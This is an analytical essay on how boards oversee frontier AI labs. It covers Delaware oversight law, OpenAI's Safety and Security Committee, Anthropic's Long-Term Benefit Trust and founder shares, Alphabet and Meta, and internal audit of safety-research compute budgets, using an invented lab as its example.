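Delaware law sets the duties of directors at Anthropic and at OpenAI's main business, because both are Delaware corporations. In 1996, the state's Court of Chancery ruled in a case about Caremark, a health care company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. The court held that directors must try in good faith to make sure that information about such problems reaches them. Since 2006, the state's Supreme Court has treated directors as liable if they utterly fail to set up a reporting system, or if they have one and consciously ignore its reports.

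Shareholders who sued directors for failing to oversee a company rarely won before *Marchand v. Barnhill* in 2019. Three people had died in a listeria outbreak linked to Blue Bell Creameries, which made only ice cream. Managers had received reports of contamination, but according to the complaint the board had no food safety committee, no regular discussion of food safety and no rule requiring managers to pass such reports on. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case go ahead because food safety was "mission critical" for the company.

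The Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of the 737 MAX had killed 346 people. The complaint alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that the directors heard about it only when management chose to tell them. Both courts decided only that the complaints were strong enough to proceed, and both cases settled before a trial on whether the directors had broken their duty.

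A court could easily regard the risk of a model causing a catastrophe as mission critical for a frontier lab. But the duty is to have a system for monitoring that risk and to respond to what it reports, and does not require any particular budget. If the directors of the invented lab receive a proper report on safety research, discuss it, and let management cut the compute for that research from 4 units to 2, they have probably met their duty. Directors who never asked about safety could be in breach even if management gave it 20 units.

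Courts are also reluctant to apply the duty to ordinary business risk. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed claims that Citigroup's directors should have foreseen its losses on subprime mortgages. In 2022 it dismissed a suit over the hacking of the software company SolarWinds, although the complaint alleged that the full board had not discussed cybersecurity for about two years. The directors had broken no law on cybersecurity, and the court saw no bad faith. A lab's safety budget looks much like a business judgement unless a law applies to it. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own published framework, so a board that ignored reports of violations would have a weaker defence.

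### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with Sam Altman as a member. He left that September, when the company made it an independent board committee under Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with its safety concerns.

The committee's powers became harder to remove in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. Such a corporation must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, agreed on conditions under which they would not oppose the change. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, set out those conditions in a public statement.

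Under those conditions, the committee belongs to the foundation. It can review how the business develops and releases models, and it can require safeguards or stop a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair cannot be a director of the business but can attend its board meetings as an observer. On safety and security questions, directors of the business must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns. The committee has more power than most audit committees, which cannot stop a product.

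The conditions do not give the committee a say over how compute or staff are divided. Its power to require safeguards could still have a large effect on the budget. If it refused to clear a model until the company had monitored it properly, management would have to find the chips and engineers to do that. But this works only for tasks connected with a release, so the committee could not easily use it to protect a three-year research project on deception in future models. OpenAI did not name the people who approved its 2026 training pauses, so it is unclear whether the committee played any part in them.

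The conditions may not be permanent either. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) said it wouldn't surprise him if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement because its structure made a share listing difficult. OpenAI would need their consent, so the agreement is harder to change than a policy that management and the board can rewrite by themselves.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

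Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and opened 34 per cent above the offer price, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Two days earlier, Anthropic had filed its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), whose cover gives the same terms of control that the company published in October.

| Holder | Share class | Voting power |
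|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | T | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| Seven co-founders, through one company | F | 50.1 per cent of votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
| Other employees | E | Votes on certain limited matters |
| Public investors | A | One vote per share |
| Mainly strategic business partners | N | None, except where the law requires it |

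Neither the trust's share nor the founders' special share carries any right to profits. The trust elects four of the seven directors (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). Public shareholders cannot outvote either the trust or the founders.

The important change was the addition of a founders' share before the public filing. The first confidential draft had no such share and left control with the trust, according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). The share has no expiry date. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If the founders cannot agree, its votes are cast in proportion to everyone else's. The founders could tie if one of the seven left and the other six split evenly, and public investors would then have more influence than at any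 other time.

The trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. To protect a safety budget, it would have to persuade or replace its directors, and those directors would have to overrule or remove him. That might work in a long dispute about the company's direction, but it would be a clumsy way to recover computing power for safety work.

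The trust's majority has also been fragile. Kingston, a business ethics professor, notes that Anthropic announced in April 2026 that trust-appointed directors had become a majority of the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that by early October one of the trust's four seats was vacant. That left three directors from the trust and three others, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. Under the company's rules at the time, the chief executive could break a tie, so the trust had to keep its seats filled if it wanted to restrain management.

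It is also hard to know how secure the trust is. loops found nothing in the company's certificate of incorporation that would let shareholders override it, and concluded that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. As thezvi reads the October prospectus, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them, and the trust will run the company only once enough founders have left. Employees' votes depend almost entirely on the shares they have pledged to charity. Staff therefore have a part in a serious conflict, but no vote on the safety budget.

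Anthropic's board has a two-member safety and risk committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Because the founders hold most of the votes, Nasdaq treats the company as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some rules on independent directors. This allows Daniela Amodei, the president, to sit on the committee that nominates directors. Members of the audit committee, which oversees the company's accounts, must still be independent, a stricter standard than Anthropic has to meet for its safety and risk committee.

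### Labs inside Alphabet and Meta

Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs belong to companies whose boards also oversee advertising, privacy, competition law and much else. DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but the talks ended without one in 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported. Alphabet's directors can ask about safety research at the lab, but how much compute one of its teams gets is a decision several levels below those they would normally see.

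Founders also control both parent companies. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold most of the votes at Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta. In October 2026 Meta announced that it would issue a new class of non-voting shares. Legal 500 reports that a shareholder has challenged the plan in Delaware, arguing that it is a way to preserve Zuckerberg's control.

A regulator can nevertheless create a board committee that a controlling founder cannot simply dismiss. When the Federal Trade Commission settled a privacy case with Facebook, now Meta, in 2019, its order required an independent privacy committee of the board. An independent nominating committee would choose the members, and only a supermajority could remove them. Zuckerberg also had to certify every quarter that the company was complying, with penalties for a false statement. In 2023 the commission alleged that Meta had not fully complied,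 which Meta disputed.

Alphabet's case comes even closer to a budget floor. Shareholders sued its directors over violations of competition law, and in a 2025 settlement the company agreed to spend $500 million on compliance over ten years and to create a separate board committee for risk and compliance. A settlement can therefore set a budget even though Delaware's oversight duty doesn't. But the amount averages $50 million a year, which is small for a company of Alphabet's size, and shareholders had to sue to get it.

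On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed a White House accord that asks companies to do some of this voluntarily. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee, but nobody can enforce it in court. Its effects would also vary by company, because a committee of Alphabet's board is much further removed from the people who divide a lab's chips than a committee of Anthropic's board is.

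### Quarterly meetings and weekly changes

A board that meets four times a year cannot keep track of compute that is reallocated every week. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or about $480 million a week, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*. The company spent $5 billion on short-term capacity in the third quarter.

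Suppose the invented lab's management takes 2 of safety research's 4 units two weeks after a board meeting and returns them six weeks later. Safety research loses 12 of the 52 unit-weeks it was due that quarter, and the directors can't discuss the loss until their next meeting, five weeks after the chips are returned.

Audit committees handle a similar problem by approving the controls on payments and hearing about serious exceptions, rather than approving every payment. A safety committee could do the same with the weekly usage reports. In the invented lab, the head of infrastructure already has to act after two weeks of serious shortfall. If the committee's chair were alerted at the same point, the chair could call the chief executive without waiting for a meeting, and four weeks of the loss would still be avoidable.

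### Information and internal audit

Most of what directors know comes from the managers they supervise. Boeing's directors allegedly heard management's account of the first crash and treated the crash largely as a public relations problem. A lab's executives could give an accurate presentation about safety research and leave out how long safety researchers' computing jobs had waited for chips.

Jonas Schuett, a researcher in AI governance, offers the best reply in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023). Internal auditors work for the company but report to the board, usually through its audit committee, and check whether the company's risk management works. He argues that they could find practices that fail, inform directors more accurately about the danger and receive reports from whistleblowers. Internal auditors differ from safety researchers, who study the models,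 and from outside auditors, who usually check less often and know the company less well.

For a compute budget, the auditors could start with fairly simple checks. They could compare the scheduler's log with the division that the budget committee approved, check a random sample of jobs labelled as safety work, and ask researchers which experiments they had given up for lack of chips. They would report to the directors without first clearing the findings with the head of research.

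In Aghion and Tirole's model, directors can gain real authority without any new formal power if they become more likely to learn the relevant facts. Suppose, for illustration, that management knows these facts 90 per cent of the time and directors learn them independently 10 per cent of the time. Management's choice prevails when management knows the facts and the directors don't, which happens in 81 per cent of cases. If internal audit raises the directors' chance of learning the facts to 40 per cent, management's share falls to 54 per cent.

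Schuett concedes that internal audit slows a company down, that it depends on the auditors' ability to recognise bad practice, and that executives may capture it. Boards usually guard against capture by approving the chief auditor's appointment, pay and budget. Hiring internal auditors could also add to the demand for a small supply of skilled people.

Few labs had promised anything like this when Stelling and colleagues examined 12 companies' safety frameworks, and seven scored zero for involving internal audit. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function, but Nasdaq, where Anthropic, Alphabet and Meta trade, does not. Many Nasdaq companies have one anyway, though its work may cover only finance and legal compliance.

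Stelling and colleagues found that the typical company lagged furthest behind its peers' best practice in governance. The median governance score was 20 per cent, whereas a company that copied the best practice on every criterion would score 75 per cent. They suggest that labs can borrow governance practices from other industries, while some methods for analysing AI risk do not exist yet. That favours Schuett's proposal, because a lab can hire an auditor while alignment remains unsolved.

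### Who can judge the work, and against what standard?

A director who understands a balance sheet may be unable to judge an experiment on deceptive models. Anthropic's trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, the national security expert Richard Fontaine and, since October, the physicist Christopher Stubbs, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. thezvi thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. People who do know AI safety often work for a lab, own shares in one or hope to be hired by one.

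OpenAI's choice of Kolter shows that a board can find a specialist. One may be enough if the other directors ask good questions and the committee can pay for advice. Sarbanes-Oxley takes a similar approach to accounting, since a company must disclose whether its audit committee includes a financial expert, but not every member has to be one. After the 737 MAX case, Boeing agreed to add a director with experience of aviation safety. Directors can also follow much of a budget dispute without technical knowledge. For example, any competent director can see that safety research was promised 4 units and received 3.

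The lack of an accounting standard is harder to overcome. When auditors examine revenue, they compare the company's figure with detailed published rules. Regulation also sets deadlines for the figures. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* explains that Anthropic's June accounts would have become too old to use in its listing on 13 November, so it needed to supply September's. No standard defines spending on safety research, and no rule sets a deadline for reporting it. Anthropic's method would classify some projects differently from Dean and Larsen's.

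A board can still adopt its own written definition and have somebody check that management applies it consistently. Accountants already offer agreed-upon procedures engagements, in which the client specifies the checks and the accountant reports the results without an overall opinion. An auditor might reclassify 200 randomly chosen jobs under the lab's rule and report how many labels differed. Directors would learn whether this year's 4 per cent was measured the same way as last year's. They could not use the results to compare their lab with a rival, and the checks would not show whether the definition itself was a good one.

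### Founder control and weak sanctions

Directors who owe their seats to a founder may hesitate to defend a budget that the founder wants to cut. This is a serious weakness at Meta. At Anthropic, the founders' votes could either protect safety research or hurt it. Public shareholders might want the company to move chips from safety research to serving customers, and the founders can refuse. But that protection lasts only while the seven founders care about safety, and an institution is supposed to work without depending on the views of a few particular people.

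The trust's four seats are a partial answer. Nasdaq's audit committee rule is another, because it bars a controlling founder from joining that committee or putting an executive on it. A lab could voluntarily apply the same rule to its safety committee, or regulators could require it, as the Federal Trade Commission did with Facebook's privacy committee.

Even independent directors have few ways to punish a breach. The strongest is to dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, but a staff revolt brought him back within days. The reasons for that dismissal were complicated, but any lab's directors will remember that it was reversed. Smaller sanctions, such as withholding part of a bonus or refusing to approve the next compute contract, are easier to use because nobody has to leave.

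Directors face little personal financial risk. Boeing's current and former directors settled a lawsuit for $237.5 million, but their insurers paid it. That sum would cover Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs for about three and a half days at its average rate for the first nine months of 2026. In a listed public benefit corporation, shareholders who together hold 2 per cent of the shares, or $2 million worth if that is less, can sue over how directors balanced profit against the public purpose. Many of Anthropic's new investors will easily meet that threshold. Members of the public whom a model might harm cannot bring such a suit. Directors win if their decision was informed, free of personal interest and not one that every sensible person would reject.

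These cases are more likely to affect boards before any lawsuit is filed. Shareholders use board minutes as evidence, so company lawyers want the minutes to show that directors discussed the central risks. A regular agenda item on safety resources would give the head of safety a reason to attend board meetings. It could also produce carefully written minutes even if nobody had seriously questioned the safety budget.

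### Which budget decisions suit a board?

Directors are best suited to decisions that last a year or more, come up rarely and require independence more than technical detail. The invented lab could divide the work as follows.

| Decision | The board's part | Who does the rest |
|---|---|---|
| The safety floor and the definition of safety work | Approves both, and any permanent reduction | The budget committee drafts them |
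| Temporary cuts below the floor | Reviews the reasons for every overruled refusal | The two signatories, then the chief executive |
| The head of safety's appointment, pay and dismissal | Approves all three | The chief executive proposes them |
| Internal audit of safety resources | Sets its budget and receives its reports | The chief auditor |
| Emergency transfers | Approves the triggers beforehand and reviews the results | On-call staff and the budget committee |
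| The quarterly division above the floor | Sees the result and asks about large changes | The budget committee |
| Weekly scheduling and the choice of experiments | Gets an alert if safety research falls well short | Infrastructure staff and safety researchers |

If only the board can change the floor, the chief executive can still approve a temporary cut on appeal, but several in a row amount to a lower floor. The board could treat a third cut within a year as a permanent reduction, which would need its approval before taking effect.

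A board's infrequent meetings do the least harm for contracts for new capacity, because the lab negotiates these months or years before the chips arrive. According to The Tech Portal, Anthropic has signed commitments worth about $895 billion, almost entirely for computing capacity, and must pay $69.8 billion of that within a year. A 4 per cent floor on that year's payments would be about $2.8 billion. Before approving such a contract, directors can ask how much of the capacity the lab will need for safety research, what kind of chips that research can use, and how many people the lab must hire to use them.
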